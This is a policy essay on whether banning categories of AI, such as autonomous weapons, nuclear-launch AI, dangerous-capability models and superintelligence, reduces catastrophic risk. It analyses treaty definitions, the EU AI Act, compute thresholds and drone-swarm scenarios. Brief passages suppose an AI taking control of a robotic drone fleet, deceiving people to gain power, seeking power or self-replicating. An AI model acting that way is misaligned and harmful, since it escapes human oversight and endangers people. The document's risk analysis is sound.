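# Does Restricting Specific Categories of AI Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

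## What it means to restrict a category of AI, and why it might reduce catastrophic risk

A category restriction prohibits or limits one class of AI system, or one use of AI, and leaves the rest unrestricted. Campaigners, governments and some AI companies have proposed such rules to protect against catastrophe. They think a few kinds of AI are far more dangerous than the rest, and that rival states might give those up long before they would agree to slow AI as a whole. It is much less clear whether giving them up would make a catastrophe less likely, and by how much.

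Diplomats have spent more than a decade on one example, a ban on weapons that choose human targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates it may not know which target it will strike, when, or where. A drone whose remote operator picks the target is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a similar mix of prohibition and regulation, in a new protocol to the Convention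 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members of the CCW, a 1980 treaty, decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

If states adopted the ban and complied with it, it would probably prevent some unlawful killings, which many supporters consider reason enough. Most of the humanitarian case rests on the law that protects civilians in war and on who is responsible for a machine's mistake. A ban could address both concerns successfully without changing the chance of a war between great powers.

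Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a great-power war, a mass-casualty attack, or permanent loss of human control over AI. Some laws use a lower threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. One bad industrial accident would meet that threshold, so a rule might greatly reduce the risks covered by the California law while barely reducing the risk of these larger harms.

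The case for restricting specific categories of AI starts from the technology's generality. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. They argue that a promise of "no AI" in war would resemble a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which nobody could have kept or even defined. States of that period did try to limit specific industrial products, such as submarines and poison gas, and some of those limits held.

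### Where a rule can act

Scharre and Lamberth classify arms control by the stage of a weapon's life it applies to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies earliest, by keeping states from getting the underlying technology. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions leave the technology unrestricted but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the number of weapons. Other agreements govern only how armies use a weapon in war.

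A restriction on AI can apply to development, possession, deployment or use. Development is building a system. Possession is holding a finished one, which for an AI model means having a copy of its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Deployment is putting a system into service or giving people access to it, and use is a particular act done with it. Caps on quantity suit AI models much less well than missiles, because anyone with the hardware to run a thousand copies of a model can make them from one.

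A rule on development applies before anyone can use the system to do harm, but it also prevents any good the system would have done, and someone has to monitor the laboratories. A rule on use preserves those benefits but leaves many people with access to a dangerous tool, so it depends on their restraint when the temptation to misuse it is greatest. Deployment falls between these two stages. Under restricted release, a company gives only selected users access to a model or its dangerous abilities. This is impossible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer can no longer withdraw or limit it. Any rule on deploying such a model therefore has to take effect before the parameters go online.

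Four instruments can carry a restriction:

- A treaty binds the states that join it.
- National law binds people and companies in one jurisdiction, as the European Union's AI Act does when it bans social scoring.
- Under a unilateral state policy a government limits itself without waiting for anyone else. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found with one.
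- A company commitment is a developer's own promise about what it will build, release or sell, and the developer can rewrite it.

Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status made little difference to whether past restraint held, which is a reason to take informal instruments seriously.

Four of the categories that people have proposed to restrict could plausibly lead to harm on the largest scale. The first is autonomous weapons, where much of the argument concerns meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop when a weapon attacks. The second is AI in nuclear launch decisions. A ban on handing the decision to a machine would still permit decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. The third is models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities. Proposals for these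 usually set a capability threshold, a level of measured dangerous ability at which restrictions begin to apply. The fourth is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Proposals here target development, because a rule on use would assume that people could still control the system after building it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, combined several of these categories in a single demand, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It was released in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI to be prohibited without exception. The signatories want governments to agree on such lines internationally, with working enforcement, by the end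 of 2026. The campaign gives examples but endorses none in particular, leaving scientists and diplomats to decide the list.

The examples restrict either how people use AI or how the system itself behaves. Under restrictions on use, no government may delegate nuclear launch authority to AI, and no army may use a weapon to kill without meaningful human control. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to explain how restrictions on behaviour differ. A use restriction forbids the authorities to run mass surveillance in public spaces, even if their system is technically able to do it. A behaviour restriction forbids an AI agent asked to keep a house secure from tracking the neighbours' movements, even if the owner tells it to.

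In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors observe that rules on how AI is used typically work after the fact, through penalties, as most constraints on human conduct do, while rules on how AI behaves can work beforehand, through design requirements, licensing and certification. If a harm is irreversible, only rules that work beforehand are of much use, although the threat of a penalty may deter some people.

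The campaign's list does not follow the distinction strictly. It classes a ban on deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour rule, though the ban is really an instruction to companies about what not to release. Compliance with behaviour rules is also hard to prove. The OECD essay puts the burden on developers to show, before deployment, that a system will not cross a line even when a user is trying to trick it. On whether the makers of today's large language models could show this, the essay says "probably they cannot". Read strictly, then, some behaviour rules would keep most current chatbots off the market. That would be a far broader restriction than the phrase "red line" suggests, so governments would presumably resist it.

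As of late November 2026, it appears that governments will not meet the deadline either. The campaign had hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, would produce defined red lines. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for worldwide controls, and the next Dialogue is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In September, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks for mandatory testing before deployment and a possible new UN institution. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Its organisers chose not to ask for any pause or slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή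 εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

Then, on 23 November, Guterres asked states for a global framework on AI risk "within a year"|

That date already falls outside the campaign's deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) both reported the request. Guterres made it at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, whose final document mostly called for investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

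The campaign's deadline was ambitious even by its own plan. Its main demand is that red lines be in force by the end of 2026, but the steps it suggests would produce only a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement by then, either of which would allow negotiations to begin.

### The argument in five premises

Missing a date does not show that the idea is wrong. The claim that restricting a category reduces catastrophic risk depends on five premises:

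1. People can define the category well enough to tell what falls inside it.
2. The category carries a real share of catastrophic risk.
3. The rule acts before the harm.
4. The actors who matter accept the rule and obey it.
5. The risk does not reappear somewhere else.

The first two are in tension. "Autonomous self-replication", an AI system copying itself without human approval, involves identifiable events, and the OECD essay describes it as fairly easy to define. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task is, in a sense, seeking power. But power-seeking may cover more of what people fear. A drafter who narrows a category until every case is clear can end up restricting only behavior that would never have caused a catastrophe.

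The third premise is partly about timing. If regulators adopt a threshold after a dangerous model is already available for download, the threshold does nothing about that model, though it may cover the next one.

As for the fourth, a long list of signatories is poor evidence if the states that build the system are missing from it. Those that do sign will want verification, a way to check that others are keeping the agreement, because few governments will hold back if they suspect that a rival has not. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that few arms agreements have had no violations, and that partly successful ones can still reduce harm.

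The fifth premise concerns displacement, the movement of risk from a restricted category to an unrestricted system, supplier or country. A company might move to a laxer jurisdiction, or an army might buy a weapon that falls just outside the definition. The 1899 restriction on gas-filled projectiles did not cover gas in canisters, and Germany used this gap in its early gas attacks in the First World War. Substitution does not always mean that a restriction has failed, because only some of the risk may move. The ban on permanently blinding lasers still allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily and so do less damage than the weapons they replace.

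### Putting the premises into a formula

A little bookkeeping shows how the premises combine:

Proportional reduction in total risk = s × e × (1 − d) + x

Here s is the category's share of all catastrophic risk, e is the fraction of that share the rule prevents, and d is the fraction of the prevented risk that comes back through displacement. The last term, x, is any indirect gain or loss outside the category, as a fraction of total risk. For example, it would count as a gain if an agreement made the next one easier to reach, and as a loss if it worsened relations between rivals.

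In a hypothetical example, a category accounts for 10% of catastrophic risk (s = 0.10), the rule prevents half of that (e = 0.5), 40% of the prevented risk reappears elsewhere (d = 0.4), and there are no indirect effects (x = 0). The rule then reduces catastrophic risk by 0.10 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.03, or 3%. This reduction is relative to the existing risk, so a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period would fall to 9.7%, not 7%.

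The other rows below are equally invented.

| Case | s | e | d | x | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 3% lower |
| Broad category, weak rule | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 3% lower |
| Narrow category, strong rule | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 | 3% lower |
| Substitute more dangerous than the original | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0 | 1% higher |
| Indirect loss outweighs the direct gain | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 1% higher |

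A weak rule on a broad category can thus reduce risk as much as a strict rule on a narrow one, so neither breadth nor strictness is valuable in itself. The share s also limits how much risk a restriction can remove. Ignoring indirect effects, and assuming that substitutes don't themselves reduce risk, even a perfect ban on the category in the first row could remove at most a tenth of the total.

An e of one half is harder to reach than it looks. Suppose the actors who accept the rule account for 80% of the category's risk, their compliance would remove 80% of that share, and the rule arrives in time to achieve 80% of that reduction. Then e is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

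Nobody has measured these quantities for any of the four categories in a way that others accept. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus even on which AI risk modelling methods are state of the art. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways components can fail and giving each a probability. But no such list is complete for a general-purpose AI system, because it works in open-ended settings, and the harm depends on attackers and defences as much as on the model. Jackson and colleagues also warn that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified".

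That warning applies to the formula too. A stricter rule may raise both e and d, because people have more reason to look for a substitute when a rule takes more away. Military value probably makes e lower where s is higher, because the systems that could decide a war may carry much of the danger and are the ones states will be slowest to give up. The shares can also overlap. If an autonomous weapon started a clash that an AI adviser then helped to turn nuclear, the catastrophe would belong to two categories, and adding their shares would count it twice.

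## How the boundary of a restricted category is drawn

People must define a restricted category before they can estimate its share of catastrophic risk or enforce a rule against it. The definition also has to work for systems whose owners want to avoid the restriction. A drafter can define the category by how people use a system, its design or target, its measured capability, the computing power used to train it, or its behaviour. Each criterion requires a court or an inspector to examine something different.

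### Five kinds of boundary

A boundary drawn by use forbids certain uses of a technology but leaves the technology itself legal. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans inferring the emotions of employees or students from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A court would examine contracts, settings, logs and witness testimony to determine what an employer did with the software and why. The ban may prohibit a tool that a nervous employee would like to use to practise presentations. It doesn't cover software that infers the same emotions from the wording of emails, because wording isn't biometric data.

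The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines them by design, as mines made to explode when a person touches them or comes near. An inspector can check this by taking the fuse apart. The definition includes mines that switch themselves off after a few hours and would probably have hurt no civilian. Some governments read it as excluding mines meant for vehicles, even if the fuse is sensitive enough for a person to set off.

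A capability threshold uses test results to decide whether a model belongs in the restricted category. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach in AI to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Such a threshold can restrict a model even if its knowledge of virology mostly helps vaccine researchers. It also misses any ability that the testers fail to draw out, and testing a model on its own can miss what it does when connected to other software.

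Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold covers a large model that its developer trained badly, but misses a small one that is dangerous in a single field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to cover such small models by setting its reporting threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for most models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

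Enforcing a boundary by behaviour requires someone to run the system, try to provoke the forbidden act and read the logs. A rule of this kind misses anything the system doesn't do during testing. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), provides an example. It says that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning in real time. Read literally, this might cover a drone that reroutes itself around a jammer. Türkiye seems to have seen the problem. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, it stated for the record in September 2026 that the later version of this paragraph still permits navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised.

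### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the US Department of Defense and the CCW's expert group all define an autonomous weapon by what it does. They disagree about how weapons in the category should be treated, and about how specific a person's choice of target must be for a weapon to fall outside it.

The ICRC's definition matches the one already given. Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026) explains that once the user has switched the weapon on, its sensors and software compare what they detect with a stored description of a target, which specialists call a target profile.

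The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is much narrower than this definition. The ban, set out in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), covers developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. Its wording closely follows the mine treaty's. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

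The ICRC would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

US policy is in Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense rule. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) still cites the January 2023 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, but adds a second class, semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It applies to both classes, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" (text annotated in Scharre, 2023).

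US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and every design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon in the restricted category therefore needs a review, which the Pentagon conducts internally.

The CCW group adopted its own definition by consensus in September 2026, as part of a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. It covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Hours earlier, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the text. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", and the group had considered and rejected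 definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

In den Bosch also explained the main exception in the same United Nations transcript. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a "specific group of targets" such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon falls within the definition.

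Much of the preceding argument was about single words, including "lethal". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping that word. Most states objected that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and that the word could exempt systems that only injure people or destroy objects. The December 2025 draft kept the word but specified that non-lethal uses do not exclude a weapon from the category.

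States disagreed more over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require identification as well as selection and engagement, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. If the definition lists the three tasks separately, a government might argue that its weapon is not autonomous because a person nominally performs one of them. The "capable of" reading closes much of this loophole, since a machine able to do all three counts even when a person does one.

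According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots was still unhappy because it thought states had diluted the text in the last hours of the talks. The definition appeared to be one of the parts affected.

### The hard cases

No court has ruled on the cases below. The table applies the wording of each text to them, and the CCW column follows the chair's recorded understanding.

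| Case | ICRC definition and proposals | US Directive 3000.09 | CCW elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | A rudimentary autonomous weapon; the proposed ban covers it if a person can trigger it | Outside, because the directive excludes mines | Unclear for a simple pressure fuse; inside if sensors match a vehicle to a stored profile |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Autonomous, but allowed with limits, because missiles are military by nature | Autonomous; exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship | Inside, even though its purpose is defensive |
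| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | Autonomous, but allowed with limits | Autonomous; needs senior review | Inside, because people choose only the class of target |
| Piloted drone that guides itself over the last stretch | Outside, if it can strike only what the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside, unless it can switch to another target by itself |
| Swarm with a target list that a person approved | Outside if the list names particular objects; inside if it describes types, and banned if those include people | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected the targets or a specific group; otherwise autonomous | Outside if the list names particular targets or a formation; inside if it describes types |

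A ship's missile defence is typically a system like Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) includes among short-range air defences. A total ban on autonomous weapons would remove a ship's last protection against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, which is one reason the serious proposals don't ban the whole category.

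Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examines the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signals and dives at a radar whose signal matches, aborting if the radar goes silent. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, but the Harpy selects the particular radar, so all three definitions count it as autonomous. Many other loitering munitions have a pilot who chooses the target, so they belong with the drone in the next row.

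The swarm is harder to classify because "target list" can mean almost anything. A commander who approves twelve vehicles after looking at a photograph of each has chosen the targets, while one who approves "armoured vehicles in this valley" has chosen only a type and an area, and the machines choose the individual vehicles. The cases in between are difficult, and they're older than AI. Engineers designed the US Army's ATACMS missile to carry six submunitions as far as 190 miles, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. Each submunition would find and attack an armoured vehicle on its own, but only within a concentrated group that a person had selected. By the chair's account of a "specific group", this weapon would probably fall outside the CCW definition too.

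Some delegates at the September session were concerned that excluding fire-and-forget weapons would make the definition too narrow, according to a United Nations transcript. Existing law cannot settle where to draw the line, because lawyers also disagree about what the law means. It requires attackers to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) notes that some read this phrase as allowing a whole class of targets.

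None of these definitions depends on scale, which may be their most important feature for catastrophic risk. The CCW category includes a single Harpy but could exclude a thousand drones that divide the targets in an enemy brigade among themselves, so long as an officer identified the brigade.

### Two tiers, and the software update

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a mix of prohibition and regulation, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a version in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of war, and place limits and requirements on all others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

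The December 2025 draft shows what each tier might contain. It would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use of a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It also recommends that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon be able to disable itself.

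In this version, the prohibited tier mostly repeats existing law. That could make the law clearer, but it prevents little that armies were entitled to do before. The ICRC wanted its ban on targeting people partly so that the text would "not merely restate" the law of war. But in the last week of talks, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Without that paragraph, the elements do less to restrict weapons before anyone uses them.

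The line between the tiers also depends on which decisions a person may leave to the machine. In the ICRC's view, people must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object. A person can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but cannot check whether a particular object is a launcher before the weapon has found it. If only people may make such judgements, he argues, every autonomous weapon is illegal and none is left in the regulated tier.

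Sari's objection is strong for a munition that roams a large area for hours. It is weaker when the user restricts the weapon to a stretch of open sea containing only warships, and the ICRC's limits on area, duration and target type are meant to require roughly that kind of restriction.

Regulation in the second tier relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise phrase that most states endorsed in 2025. Sari reports repeated complaints that the phrase is vague. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because the standard concerns people as well as machines, and an inspector can't assess people's behaviour by examining a weapon. *Target profiles* (2019), by Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, argues that human control always requires "some component of adequate human behaviour".

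Software makes the boundary even less stable. A drone that follows a tank after its pilot has chosen it already carries a camera, a processor and a program that recognises tanks. A software update could let it find the tank as well, without changing its appearance. Sometimes changing a setting is enough. Sari's other example, the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, can compare its camera images with target types it has been trained to recognise, and its users decide by policy whether it may go on to a secondary target.

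A definition based on purpose would work badly here, because the drone's maker could say it was meant for piloted use. The CCW's focus on capability is better, but the chair's statement leaves unclear whether a function counts if the maker has written it but locked it. If it does count, the category includes many weapons that nobody uses autonomously. If it doesn't, a state could keep its entire fleet outside the category in peacetime and unlock the function with one update when a war begins.

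Under the December draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. In both cases, the state that owns the weapon decides whether a change is big enough to require the review or testing.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

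Article 5 of the AI Act is probably the best-known list of banned AI practices, and it draws its lines mainly by use. Since February 2025 it has prohibited:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
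- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, with the exceptions already mentioned;
- using biometric data to infer such things as a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

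A 2026 EU amendment adds AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the restricted categories from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The bans in Article 5 protect privacy, equality and dignity, mostly one person at a time. None of them covers weapons, pathogens or AI that escapes human control. The ban on manipulation comes closest, since a system might deceive people to gain power, but it applies to techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, whatever the scale. In the earlier formula, the share s of catastrophic risk that Article 5 covers is very small, even if Europe enforces it perfectly. Europe adopted Article 5 for other reasons, so this isn't a failure of the law, but it makes the article weak evidence that banning categories prevents catastrophes.

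The Act could not restrict autonomous weapons. It excludes AI sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, no matter by whom, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. This boundary also depends on use. Image-recognition software used only to guide missiles falls outside the Act, but the Act applies if police start using the same software to search for suspects.

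### Why a compute threshold wears out

The AI Act's rules on catastrophe are those for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. The Act identifies the models mainly by whether their training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This threshold's great advantage is that a developer can work out the figure before training begins. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at about 40% of their peak speed, would reach it in about a month.

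What a given amount of compute can buy keeps changing, however. Researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so that a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations. If the amount needed halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the amount that the original model took. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated h for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using results from 2012 to 2023. Their central estimate was about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. For a model that took exactly 10^25 FLOP, that range makes a large difference within three years:

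| Halving time | FLOP needed three years later | Fraction of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 | about 1/147 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 | about 1/23 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 1/6 |

Even on the slowest of these estimates, a developer could match the original model after three years while staying far below the threshold. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months.

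Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question whether any single rate applies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each had improved efficiency. The gains they could account for totaled less than a hundredfold, while the earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Some innovations, above all the switch to the transformer design that modern language models use, help large models much more than small ones, and allowing for this closed most of the gap. If they are right, small developers catch up more slowly than the table suggests, and the threshold remains effective against them for somewhat longer.

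Neither study covers everything that weakens a threshold. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a trained model use more computing power on each question. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous systems. It also catches more harmless ones, because cheaper chips bring ordinary commercial models above 10^25 FLOP.

Lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve would keep dangerous models in the restricted category, but it would also bring in more and more developers whose models pose little risk. Raising the threshold to spare those developers would exclude dangerous models. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold, and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the model's measured abilities. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their models don't belong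 in the category. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine first than for deciding which to restrict.

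## Whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe

Some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's missile defence, threaten almost nobody except the people firing missiles. People who think other autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe describe two ways this could happen. In the first, a few people use a huge number of cheap drones to kill civilians, without needing an army to operate them. In the second, autonomous weapons make a great-power war more likely to start or harder to stop, and most of the deaths come from other weapons, especially nuclear ones.

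### Mass killing by a few people

With ordinary weapons, doing twice as much harm takes twice as many guns and twice as many soldiers to fire them. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, points out that a swarm of autonomous drones needs only one person to activate it, however large it is. Jones was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which terrorists attack a university with small drones.

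Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, estimated the cost of such an attack in 2020. He supposed that mass production could cut the cost of a small armed drone to $100. If half the drones succeeded, each death would take two drones and cost $200. He doubled this to $400 to allow for delivery, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He also cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on central San Francisco would kill about 200,000. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of a development programme that costs billions.

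Aguirre also thought leaders would be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons, because drones would leave a city standing and could kill selectively. That selectivity might ease the conscience of someone who wanted to kill only one group. Jones lists ethnic cleansing among the dangers for the same reason.

This would be a realistic danger only if drones were that cheap and effective. Someone would also have to obtain 200,000 of them and want to kill civilians on this scale, and the drones would have to reach people before those people took shelter or shot them down. A critic who replied to Aguirre's essay disputed nearly all of these assumptions.

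The critic wrote that drones in Aguirre's price range could fly only about 100 metres, and that those that could fly several kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. A swarm released from one place could therefore threaten only a small area. At a guessed speed of 20 km/h, even longer-range drones would need half an hour to reach everyone within 10 km, and by then people would have heard them or been warned by phone. Most people are in buildings or vehicles at any moment, and they would have to stay there only until the drones' batteries ran out. A city that expected such attacks could also cover its pavements and launch defensive drones.

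The critic's other main objection was that terrorist groups lack the industrial capacity to make hundreds of thousands of purpose-built killing machines, and that an army that made them would be unlikely to lose them to terrorists.

Aguirre largely accepted that small states are a bigger worry than terrorists, but he replied that manufacturers export drones and that state-owned weapons do reach other groups. He thought the critic had assumed that attackers would barely improve their drones while every vulnerable place acquired layers of defence. He added that even if those defences worked, they would be expensive, and people would have to live with the fear. The critic answered that defenders' technology will also improve if attackers' technology does.

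Neither of them had much evidence, but Aguirre's own arithmetic shows how much depends on defence. If shelter and countermeasures cut the share of drones that kill someone from 50% to 5%, the attacker needs two million drones instead of 200,000. The cost rises tenfold to $400 million, which many states could still afford. Two million is roughly what Ukraine produced in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A country at war can evidently build that many, but it is hard to imagine a terrorist group doing so, or a small state doing so unnoticed.

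This makes the first route mainly a danger from states, which already have other ways to kill 100,000 people. With autonomous weapons, a government would no longer need thousands of pilots willing to take part in a massacre. How much that adds to the risk depends on how often soldiers' unwillingness has held governments back, which neither Aguirre nor his critic tried to estimate.

### From a massacre to the end of civilisation

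An attack that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe by the standard used here, but humanity would easily survive it. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin asked what it would take for drones to kill almost everyone. At Aguirre's figure of $400 a death, killing eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion. Turchin assumed that a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on a single weapon. If it built one drone per person, with the world population rounded to ten billion, it could spend only $10 on each, but the cheapest suitable camera drones cost about $30.

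He therefore set out the conditions under which drones could become a global risk:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after engineers have fitted AI as capable as a self-driving car's into a small drone.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps with the help of larger ones.
- They outnumber the protected targets and can get past the defences.
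- The world is in an arms race or an intense conflict, or else a cyberattack or a mistaken order sends out an enormous fleet.

Turchin considered the price achievable. He used a standard rule of thumb that making a thousand times as many units cuts the cost of each about sevenfold, which gave roughly $1.30 per drone. He also expected defences to lag behind, because lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, nets fail under repeated attacks, and protecting people with other drones requires a great many of them.

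All these conditions would have to hold at once. Turchin put the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1%, but he did not calculate this from the conditions, so it is best read as "possible but unlikely". He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to a collapse during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. In that case, banning drones would remove only part of the danger.

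He also raised a possibility that doesn't depend on anyone ordering a massacre. An AI that had to invent its own weapons before it could harm humanity would need to be extraordinarily capable. If armies had already built a vast robotic force, a much simpler program could do the same harm by taking control of it, and so could a hacker. Much of this danger comes from the fleet's size and central control. Remotely piloted drones might be almost as dangerous as autonomous ones if an intruder could replace their software, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

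### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine and Libya

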